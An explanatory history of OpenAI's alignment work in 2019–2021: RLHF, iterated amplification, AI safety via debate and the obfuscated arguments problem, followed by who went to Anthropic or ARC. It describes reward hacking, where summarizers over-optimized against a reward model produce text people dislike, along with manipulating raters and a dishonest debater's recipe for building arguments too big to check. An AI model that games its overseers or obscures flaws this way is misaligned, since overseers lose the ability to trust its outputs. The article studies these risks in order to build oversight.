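# How OpenAI's alignment team divided in 2020–2021: Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and those who stayed

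## What was OpenAI's alignment team, and what problem was it working on?

In the winter of 2020–21 several researchers concerned with AI safety left OpenAI, which had recently built the language model GPT-3, and started two new organisations. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to plan a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Paul Christiano, who ran the alignment team, left at the end of January 2021. On 27 April *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced his non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC); he was at first its only staff member. Amodei's project, Anthropic, became public on 28 May, when it announced $124 million of investment, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president (Anthropic, 2021).

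In AI research, "alignment" means getting AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI had several groups working on safety, and only one of them later took the name Alignment. Short accounts of these months usually say that OpenAI's alignment team split in two, with the experimenters going to Anthropic and the theorists to ARC. Whether that is right depends largely on who counts as part of the team.

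### The four safety teams

In slides for a talk on 24 April 2019, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), the OpenAI computer scientist Geoffrey Irving divided the company into three branches: capability, safety and policy. He labelled the diagram partial. The capability researchers tried to make machine learning do more, often by picking a hard problem, such as the video game Dota or a robotics task, and learning from working on it. The policy staff worked on trust between AI laboratories and between governments, hoping to avoid a race in which nobody has time for safety.

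Irving summarized the safety branch's purpose as making AI reliably do what people want, provided they would still want it "even if we understood all the consequences". People want many things they would reject if they could foresee the results, and a system that served only those wants would largely fail. On the next slide, Irving questioned his own summary, asking which humans it meant and what it means to understand consequences that nobody can see yet.

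He listed four subteams.

- Reflection tried to learn what people want by asking them questions. It was after the answers that people would endorse "after reflection", hence the name.
- Clarity tried to interpret neural networks, that is, to find out what goes on inside a network when it performs a task. In 2019 the aim was just to look. Later, Irving hoped, researchers might train bad thoughts away or cut them out.
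- Robustness took for granted that the training objective was the right one and asked what could still go wrong. A system might cause a disaster while it was still learning, for instance, or behave well on most inputs and badly on a few.
- Foresight studied how neural networks change as they get bigger, partly to help tell whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across the board, might arrive.

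Reflection, which OpenAI later renamed Alignment, had only seven people in the autumn of 2020. The other three teams matter here because of the earlier work of Anthropic's founders. When Anthropic launched publicly in May 2021, it listed seven items of its team's previous research, including GPT-3, the interpretation of networks through their "circuits", scaling laws and learning from human preferences. Interpretation was Clarity's subject, scaling was Foresight's, and GPT-3 belongs under capability on Irving's chart. Only learning from human preferences was clearly within Reflection's remit, so the new company's background was much wider than Reflection's work.

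Irving led Reflection first. He lists the role among his past jobs in *Why I joined AISI*, an essay about his later move to the British government's AI Safety Institute. Christiano, answering readers' questions in *AMA* in the spring of 2021, wrote that Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team. Neither man gave a date, but the handover most likely came between the second half of 2019, when Irving was one of the main researchers on a Reflection project, and the autumn of 2020, when Christiano was recruiting for the team as its head. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and credited him with having led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. That probably describes his research role more accurately than his management role.

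### Learning from people who can't always tell

About a decade ago, thought experiments about dangerous AI tended to feature a machine that took its orders too literally. In the stock example, which TIME retold in an interview with Christiano, a system is told to maximise a paper-clip factory's output and turns every atom on earth, including people, into paper clips. Writing better orders is one response, but nobody knows how to write down the things that matter most. Irving told an audience in 2019 that the field lacks satisfactory formal definitions of "moral" or "honest".

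Reflection's approach was to learn from examples of human judgment instead of a definition. The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People first look at a model's outputs and say which ones are better. Researchers then use those judgments to train a second model, the *reward model* (Irving's slides call it a reward predictor), to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. It is needed because training takes far more judgments than anyone could collect by hand. Finally, researchers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Christiano told TIME that he and his colleagues first tried RLHF on simulated robots and games, where reinforcement learning already worked well, and then moved on to language models.

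RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that a second model predicts people would rate highly, which aren't necessarily the outputs that are good. This difference matters little as long as people can tell good work from bad, but it matters a great deal when they can't.

Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang explained this with an analogy in *Writeup*, an account of their work in late 2019. Suppose you hire a physicist to answer physics questions and pay according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The layperson can judge little beyond whether an answer is clear and sounds confident. The physicist therefore gains nothing by doing the hard calculation, and may earn more with a tidy wrong answer than with a messy right one. An AI system that knows more physics than its human raters is in the physicist's position, and a reward model that has learned from those raters is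 in the employer's. So a method that works well on today's models could fail on later ones even if the method hasn't changed.

The team reasoned that if non-experts could find an arrangement that reliably got helpful answers out of human experts, the same arrangement might work for training machines. If they couldn't, that would suggest that training machines with superhuman expertise would be hard too. The team could start testing this in 2019 with ordinary people and a book of physics puzzles, without waiting for a machine that was better at physics than its raters. Irving was trying to hire social scientists for this sort of work because alignment schemes seemed to depend on how real people perform.

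The problem in the physicist example starts when people can no longer judge a machine's work, which may be well after the machine outdoes them at it. That point varies from task to task. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving remarked that he was bad at gymnastics but could still tell when someone else had done a graceful flip. Feedback from someone like that is usable, because judging is often much easier than doing. The harder case is an answer that looks great but has a hidden flaw, one that the judge would accept as a flaw if somebody pointed it out but would never find alone.

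The failure can happen even when the machine is not very clever. Barnes and colleagues mention a simulated agent that learned the wrong behaviour in a three-dimensional world because it looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human rater. Irving's example in the Future of Life Institute interview involved only people. Social scientists sent employers pairs of identical résumés, one under a white-sounding name and one under a black-sounding name, and those with white-sounding names got noticeably more calls back. A reward model that learned from those employers would also learn their prejudice.

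Training also makes a judge's mistakes matter more. A rater's occasional errors may roughly cancel out if nobody is trying to exploit them. But training steadily pushes a model toward whatever scores well, and exploiting a judge's blind spot scores very well. Irving gave an example from the board game Go in an August 2026 interview with Tom Reed. A Go program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength will learn tricks that work against that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. Irving, once a decent amateur, said the same thing happened to his own game when he played too many weak opponents.

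In his 2019 talk, Irving drew the problem as a graph of reward against the strength of the AI. One curve showed the reward a human would predict and the other showed the actual reward, and he warned that the two might diverge once the AI passed human level. (He added that although intelligence has many dimensions, "human level" still makes sense as a marker if it can fall at a different point for each task.) His next slide showed the curves staying together, which he proposed to achieve by having "AIs help supervise AIs."

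People now call this *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. In 2019 the team had two main proposals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person judges an answer with the help of a model that answers subquestions, and in debate, two models argue in front of a human judge.

Irving told Reed that he and Amodei had disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about how hard the gap between the curves would be to cross, sketching it out on blackboards. By Irving's account, Amodei thought that if you trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected some kind of shift on the way from human level to well above it, and all the available data came from before that shift. He later saw an example of good behaviour failing to carry over in Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022.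 It had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, but after his colleagues trained it to write poetry as well, it would write racist poems.

Reed replied that Sparrow was a weak model, and that a much more capable one would surely apply a rule against racism to verse too. Irving partly agreed. He said better models probably do generalise better, but developers shouldn't rely on this as heavily as they do. This is Irving's memory of a conversation from about seven years ago, and Amodei might describe it differently. Still, it is one concrete example of a disagreement, from before anybody left, about how much the team's central problem mattered.

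### Experiment and theory

The same disagreement bears on how to do the research. An experimental alignment researcher trains a model, looks at how it behaves, and changes the training in response. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) calls this an "iterative, empirical approach", in which researchers try to align the most capable systems they have and learn from what happens. A theorist describes a system that may not exist yet and a way of training it, then asks whether the training would be guaranteed to work. The result might be a proof, or a story in which the method fails. The Alignment Research Center's early 2022 notice *ARC is hiring!* says the center aims for strategies that "would continue to work regardless of how far we scaled up ML" (machine learning).

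The main argument for experiments is that machine learning has advanced for decades by people trying things. A researcher who works only on paper can also miss difficulties that turn up in the first week with a real model. But the systems people most worry about aren't available to experiment on. As an example, Irving told Reed that current models could keep up an adversarial argument for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decayed, whereas people can argue for hours. Researchers can learn little from experiments on such models about how a long argument between much stronger ones would go. On paper, they can suppose that the models are strong enough and work out what follows.

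The conclusions are only as sound as that assumption, and theorists have made little progress. Irving said in the same interview that nobody can yet write down a proof, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work.

At OpenAI, the same people worked on both theory and experiments. Irving told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he had begun with thought experiments and small mathematical models. He, Christiano and Amodei then wanted to run the safety methods they had been thinking about. Those methods involved machines and people talking problems through in language, so the three began working on language models. They made this move from theory to experiment together, before Irving went to DeepMind, Christiano to ARC and Amodei to Anthropic. Christiano, whose doctorate was in learning theory and who is now the best-known theorist of the three,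 told TIME that he had spent his four years at OpenAI on empirical research.

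## What had the team found out about amplification, debate and human feedback by the end of 2020?

By the end of 2020, the Reflection team had made learning from human feedback work well on one real task, summarizing Reddit posts. It also had two plans, iterated amplification and debate, for tasks that people can't judge. Amplification had worked on toy puzzles, and debate had run into a problem that the team didn't know how to fix.

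### Iterated amplification

Training a model requires feedback on how well it is doing. A program can provide this for a game of Go, and a person can provide it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that are harder to judge, such as designing a city's transit system, where no one person can take in everything that matters and the results take a decade to arrive. For such tasks, developers usually settle for something they can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

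They proposed letting the person use the model being trained as an assistant. The person takes a hard question and asks copies of the model a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, then writes a final answer. The model is then trained to produce in one step the answer that the person and the copies reached together. This makes the model slightly better, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns from those answers too.

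In practice the researchers ran four processes side by side:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the software records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. H′ takes over H's job and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to predict the answers that came out of step 3.

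The imitator H′ saves human time because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers and can then help H with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess, improves in much the same way, by learning to predict the results of its own longer searches. But the rules of the game determine who won, while the only standard in amplification is how H splits questions and weighs the answers. For the transit system, H would have to decide how much a cheaper design is worth if it serves some neighbourhoods badly, and the hope was that X would learn such value judgments along with the skill.

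One of the paper's five test tasks was to apply a permutation, a rule for shuffling a set of items, many times. For example, eight numbered boxes might each hold a note with the number of another box: box 1 leads to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1. Starting at box 1 and following six notes takes you to box 7.

To find where box 1 leads in six steps, you could open six boxes and find 4, 6, 2, 8, 3 and finally 7. H instead halves the distance and asks X two questions. H first asks where box 1 leads in three steps, and X answers 2. H then asks where box 2 leads in three steps, and X answers 7, which is the final answer. For an odd number of steps, H rounds the half down and opens one more box at the end. For seven steps from box 1, H asks the same two questions and then opens box 7, which leads to 5.

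H can answer questions about two or three steps without X by opening boxes one at a time. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use X to answer questions about four to seven steps, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63, the most the researchers tested. For a question about 63 steps, H asks X two questions about 31 steps and opens one box. Splitting the question helps only because X has already learned to answer the 31-step questions directly. Otherwise H would have to keep splitting until it had opened 63 boxes, which would save no work.

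The method's weakness is that mistakes add up. If X were right about each half 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, the combined answer would be right only about 90% of the time. The training curves show a small loss of this kind at each level. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on long questions than X was on the halves, but X still learned to answer the longer questions.

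Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on the correct answers for all five tasks (the others included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable in a chain of definitions). Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. This was the result they wanted, because amplification is meant for cases where nobody has the correct answers, so it only has to come close to ordinary training. It also used only 6,000 to 24,000 expert demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

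So the training loop is stable, at least on these tasks, which wasn't obvious beforehand because X learns from a target that consists partly of X. But H in these experiments was a short hand-written program. The researchers acknowledged that the results didn't show whether people can split up real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. They had also chosen tasks with known answers so they could check the results, and the list of questions they trained on already covered every subquestion that would arise. For a real task, somebody would have to draw up such a list.

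They argued by analogy that real questions can be split. Organizations often do better than any single member, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees, since they have no office politics or conflicting interests. The teamwork needn't be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. Splitting the question is plausible for comparing transit plans, where cost and ridership are fairly separate, but it is less clear that it would work for a judgment an expert makes by feel.

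### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei published *AI safety via debate* in May 2018, five months before the amplification paper, although they wrote that they had found debate while trying to understand amplification better.

In this zero-sum game, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one just to differ from the other. A human judge decides which model said the most true and useful things. After enough training, the developers can skip the debate and just ask for the answer, because a model trained against a strong opponent should have learned to open with an answer it can defend.

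Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing before a judge about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about the beaches or the price of flights, because two strong debaters go straight to the deciding point.

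In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described how debate relates to amplification. Both methods involve a huge tree of questions and subquestions. In amplification, a model learns to imitate the answer you would get by working through the whole tree. In debate, two models represent the tree internally and follow a single path down it, to a point small enough for a person to check. If a determined opponent chose the path and it still ended at a sound claim, that is evidence that the rest of the tree is sound too.

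All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They said this had to be tested case by case, but they could prove a version of it for an idealized judge.

The human judge can be modelled as a computer program that can do only quick calculations. On its own, this program can answer questions that are quick to solve. If one AI gives it an answer and some evidence, it can also handle questions whose answers are quick to check, such as a sudoku puzzle. With two debaters and enough turns, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in many board games.

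For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge is too slow to count them, so it asks Alice to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. She says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15, and the judge can check that these add up to seven. Bob knows that her count for the upper half is wrong, so he picks that half. Alice then has to split her three, and says there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the second range. She says there is one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob picks the second again. Alice now has to claim that either 14 or 15 is prime. Neither is, so she loses when the judge checks the number she chose.

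If Alice's total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, so she can only move her lie around. Sixteen numbers took four splits. A billion would take about thirty, and the judge would still check only one number at the end.

In theory, amplification also reaches PSPACE. But in its basic form, a person or a model imitating one has to think of the right subquestion, whereas in debate the opponent does, and the opponent may be much cleverer than any person. This makes short debates powerful. If there are a thousand possible holidays and Alice names a bad one, Bob only has to name a better one. Amplification would have to compare the thousand in rounds, like a knockout tournament.

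The proof, which Irving and colleagues described as an analogy, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, an assumption that later caused problems.

### Six pixels of a digit

Language models in 2018 couldn't hold a real argument, so Irving and colleagues tried the game with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the digit, but the judge, a small neural network, doesn't. One debater names the right digit and the other a wrong one. They then take turns revealing single pixels to the judge, six in all. They can choose which pixels to show but can't fake them. The judge then decides which of the two named digits fits the pixels better.

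When the judge saw six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

The honest debater did much better when the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. When the liar could win by leading the judge to any wrong digit, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so nobody could prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by showing a blank where the 8 would have a stroke.

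In this experiment, a search program rather than a trained model played the debaters, choosing each pixel by trying out 10,000 continuations against the judge itself. The experiment therefore tested the rules of the game under near-perfect play and left open whether training would produce honest players. One fear was that two models would both learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, because neither was telling any. The first to start lying again would then win.

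It also gave no evidence about human judges. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, and Irving and colleagues didn't know whether a person could follow a long debate about unfamiliar concepts. In his April 2019 slides, Irving guessed that debate might work even for systems far more capable than the judge, provided the judge was above some threshold, and that below it debate would make no progress or end in disaster. He thought people were close to the threshold but wasn't sure on which side.

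### Physics puzzles and slippery debaters

Barnes and colleagues spent the second half of 2019 finding out what happens when people play the game. The debaters understood the physics, the judges didn't, and one of the debaters had to defend a wrong answer. One question asked what happens to the water level in a glass when a floating ice cube with a big air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

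The team began by showing debate transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had read no debate or only one explanation. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

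The team then set a harder target, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. A small statistical advantage for honesty wouldn't have been very reassuring, since a better liar might eliminate it. A high target was also quicker to test, because a few failures were enough to show that a set of rules didn't work. When the team published its write-up in early 2020, it was still finding what it called "a lot of easy-to-find failures".

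Many of these came from evasion. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question, asked a new one, or repeated the most convincing part of the case, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered. This differed from the theory, in which the honest debater goes straight to the flaw in the other side's argument. So the team introduced a fixed structure. Each debater made a short argument out of a few claims, the other raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

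This also made the problem of ambiguity worse. Each argument had to fit into 250 characters, which made it hard to be precise about displacement. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air trapped inside, one dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that needn't make any water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could mean the ice alone when the opponent attacked the first half of the argument, and both when the opponent attacked the second half.

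The team's answer was *cross-examination*. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it keeps giving the same answer, the honest debater attacks whichever half that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In the simpler digit experiment, too, lying was much harder once the liar had to commit in advance.

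Human debaters can't be copied, so they imitated the rule. If a debater gave an answer the opponent hadn't expected, they returned to the original claim, agreed on what it meant, and continued the debate from there. Cross-examination seemed to help with the iceberg and similar cases. In theory, it also expanded the problems debate could handle from those in PSPACE to those in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to read. Barnes told Filan that she had once thought debate looked unpromising, given how dismal political debate is, and that being able to question saved copies had made it look much better.

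### Arguments too big to check

The next problem came up when Barnes argued both sides of a question about two water pipes. She was confident that both pipes squirt equally far if you ignore friction, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could write a plausible argument for the opposite answer from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and under the rules a debater who can't point to a flaw loses.

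Irving had anticipated a problem like this. In one of his 2019 slides, Alice argues that there are no black swans, because Bob could find one if there were any. Bob replies that he can't find one, but that this doesn't prove much. Who should win depends on how good Bob is at finding black swans, which the judge can't know.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Debate update* reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could use it on every physics question they had studied. It also gave a rough recipe. The debater starts with the answer to be defended and finds a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater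 will either be defending something true or have built up enough false assumptions to prove anything from them. Neither debater will know which assumptions are false.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false. But an honest debater who could reliably say which one, round after round, could find the factors, which is supposed to be practically impossible. So the honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof.

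Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool anyone, since the two arguments look so different. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where the honest and dishonest versions looked alike. Both were long and depended on many steps all being right. Any step the judge checks is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Checking at random doesn't help much. Suppose a dishonest argument has about a thousand steps and eight of them are wrong. An honest debater who doesn't know where the errors are has to guess which half to look at, and each guess halves the number of steps left and, on average, the number of errors among them. After ten guesses the judge is looking at a single step, and the chance that it is one of the eight is less than 1%. Bob avoided this problem in the prime-counting game only because his unlimited computing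 power let him work out which half was wrong every time.

This was a serious setback, because the team had hoped that debate could establish anything with a step-by-step argument behind it, however enormous, so long as a person could understand each step. Barnes and Christiano now thought that it could do so only for arguments small enough to search, or so robust that the conclusion would fail only if they contained many errors. An argument small enough to search hardly needs a debate, because each debater could write it out in full and a model that imitates a human checker could read all of it. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions don't rest on arguments of either kind, and that the same limit probably applied to amplification.

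Part of the trouble is that experts often have reasons that don't resemble an argument a layperson could follow. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked in hundreds of earlier problems. Spelling out the justification in small steps for a beginner produces a long, unfamiliar document, and the physicist may be no better than anyone else at finding the mistake in it.

Barnes and Christiano pointed out that Irving and others had raised the general worry years before. Their own work added evidence that people arguing in ordinary language could exploit the problem repeatedly. That evidence came from a small group of debaters and one kind of puzzle, and the recipe may not work for every claim, as Barnes later said herself. But the team wanted rules that would stand up to the most devious debater it could find, and these didn't. Barnes and Christiano thought that machine learning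 experiments or theory would now be more useful than further debates between people. When Barnes spoke to Filan in April 2021, she was no longer working on debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a protocol that gets around part of the problem. One debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other only has to put a probability on each, so the second debater can beat a muddled argument without finding the flaw. However, an honest debater can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, one that doesn't collapse if a few of its parts are slightly off. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's main theorem.

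*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains the condition with an example. In it, a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. If a debater says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so a random check has about a one in four chance of finding one. If the debater says that 50 do, a single bad paper is enough to overturn the conclusion, and the opponent would have to check all 50. The paper also gives simpler rules for the same class of problems and proves that no other rules can do substantially better if the human judge can only answer questions. It is still not known whether most important questions have stable arguments. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the 2025 protocol, praised the mathematics but wrote that it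 didn't solve the examples she had started from.

### Learning to summarize

Human feedback on its own was going much better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), published in September 2020, describes the Reflection team's largest experiment with the method. The task was to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers chose it because people can recognize a good summary but nobody has a formula for one. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote.

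The researchers started with a GPT-3-style language model that had already learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users write of their own posts. They then ran the three steps of RLHF, which they could repeat. Paid labelers picked the better of two summaries of the same post, the researchers trained a reward model on these choices (about 65,000 in the dataset the team released), and they trained the summarizer to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

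The reward model reads a post and a summary and gives a single number, r. People never supply such a number, only a choice between two summaries, so the training has to work with differences:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred summary) − r(rejected summary) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives both summaries the same score, σ is 0.5, an even chance that the person chose either one, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred summary two points higher, σ is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the preferred summary two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the average loss, so the reward model learns to score summaries in the order people would rank them, with wider gaps where their choices are easier to predict.

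The summarizer doesn't simply maximize r. Its full reward includes a penalty:

reward = r(summary) − β × log( probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model )

The average of that logarithm is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new model has drifted from the original. If training makes a summary a hundred times more likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and if β is 0.1, the summary loses 0.46 points. The penalty stops the model from always producing the same kind of summary. It also keeps the model's summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are meaningful.

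Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier reward model to test what happens as the penalty gets weaker. A little optimization produced summaries that people liked more, but with further optimization people liked them less, even as the reward model's predictions kept rising. In the end, people tended to dislike the summaries it scored highest. The result was a small version of the graph in Irving's 2019 talk, in which predicted and actual reward diverged. Here the model was no better at summarizing than its judges, but optimization had led it to produce summaries that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

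With a sensible penalty, the method worked well. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had received no feedback on those.

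The comparison isn't entirely fair to imitation, because some of the gap may be due to better data. The feedback took thousands of hours of paid work, and the researchers couldn't afford an equal amount of expertly written summaries for the imitation model. It learned instead from Reddit users' quick summaries of their own posts, which don't set a very high standard.

The team put much of its effort into working with the labelers, the people who judged the model's output. In a 2019 predecessor, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI researchers had ended up with a model that mostly copied sentences out of the text, which the labelers liked but the researchers didn't. For the 2020 project, the team gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work throughout. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about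 as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

That kind of repair is possible only when the researchers can judge the work themselves, as they could with a Reddit post.

### How the three fit together

Amplification and debate were meant for work that the researchers couldn't judge, and both could be built on top of human feedback. Barnes told Filan that she would train a reward model on the judges' decisions and then train the debaters against it, as in the summarization work. The 2018 amplification experiments used plain imitation, but Christiano and colleagues expected that for many important tasks they would learn a reward model from the amplified system instead. The training is then much the same as for Reddit summaries, but the person judging has more information. For summaries, a judge had only the post and the summary. Amplification would add the answers to subquestions,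 and debate would add an opponent's objections.

Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate a model's output. In September 2020, they listed training models to help people with the evaluation as a future direction, citing the amplification paper.

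## Who left, who stayed, and what reasons did they give?

The first page of the summarization paper shows who was on the Reflection team in September 2020. Seven of the nine authors have an asterisk beside their names, and a footnote explains that the work was the team's joint project. The seven were Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Paul Christiano, the team lead. The other two were Dario Amodei and Alec Radford, whose research had led to the GPT models.

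In August 2022 the OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton used this list to correct a belief he often encountered, that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), he reported that four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. Christiano was one of the three who had left, but Hilton didn't name the other two or say where they had gone. His count covers only that month, so some of the seven may have joined Anthropic later.

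Twenty months after Amodei left, more than half of these seven people were still at OpenAI, none was at Anthropic, and the only one known to have gone to ARC was its founder. If "the alignment team" means these seven people, the usual story of the split is mostly wrong.

### Outside the seven

Hilton described the Reflection team as the main group working on alignment "other than interpretability", which is a big exception. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic. Hilton wrote in the same post that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's old team had stayed, but most of them had changed subjects.

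Two readers replied that the count was true but misleading. One, who cautioned that they might have the story wrong, said many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked as engineers or in other jobs outside the safety teams. According to this reader, these people disagreed strongly with the company's leaders, mostly about safety. The reader said Amodei took a good share of the engineering and research talent with him, and others left because they had less hope of doing useful safety research at OpenAI after he left.

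The second reader had no inside view of OpenAI and worked partly from LinkedIn profiles, but produced a list of names. A count of seven doesn't show how senior the people who left were. The Reflection team had lost its leader. Amodei had led safety research before his promotion to vice president and was an author of the summarization paper. His sister Daniela had overseen the safety and policy teams. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a consultant to OpenAI, had worked on scaling laws, which describe the regular way models improve as they get bigger. Tom Henighan was on the safety staff but not on Reflection. The policy team's director, Jack Clark, joined Anthropic, as did Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez from the same team. The same reader pointed out that OpenAI had since hired other people who cared about alignment, including Jan Leike. Leike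 took over Christiano's old team in early 2021 and left in 2024.

Hilton responded by adding a sentence to his post. He wrote that the figure alone wasn't meant to give a complete picture of the split, which was more complicated than he could explain there.

Beth Barnes isn't on the author list, although she had run debates between people for the team, and she and Christiano had written the December 2020 report on obfuscated arguments. She later went to ARC, so adding her to the seven would make ARC's share slightly larger and leave Anthropic's at zero.

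Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, reviewed a draft of Hilton's post, which is a good reason to be wary of its passages about how much OpenAI's leaders cared about safety. Their review matters less for the count, since it is fairly easy to check where seven people work. Lowe, one of the seven, also gave feedback on the draft, and neither critic disputed the numbers.

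In March 2026 Hilton added a warning to the post, saying that many of its claims no longer held, that he had given up many of its opinions, and that OpenAI and its leaders "have a strong tendency to make misleading statements". He didn't single out the count. He still roughly agreed with his May 2024 assessment of how accurate the post had been when he wrote it, though his view had become somewhat more negative.

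### Where people went

OpenAI's announcement of December 2020 didn't name the colleagues who were leaving with Dario Amodei. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion of the announcement, readers pieced together nine names. Olah and Clark had said on Twitter that they were going. Readers added Brown, McCandlish, Henighan and Ben Mann, and then found from LinkedIn that Daniela Amodei had apparently left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Askell in February. Not everyone who left that winter was part of the project. Jacob Jackson, for example, left to work on something of his own. But one reader later estimated that 90% of the people mentioned in the discussion were by then at Anthropic.

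In *Inside Anthropic* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's interview programme *The Circuit*, Amodei said that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders still worked there.

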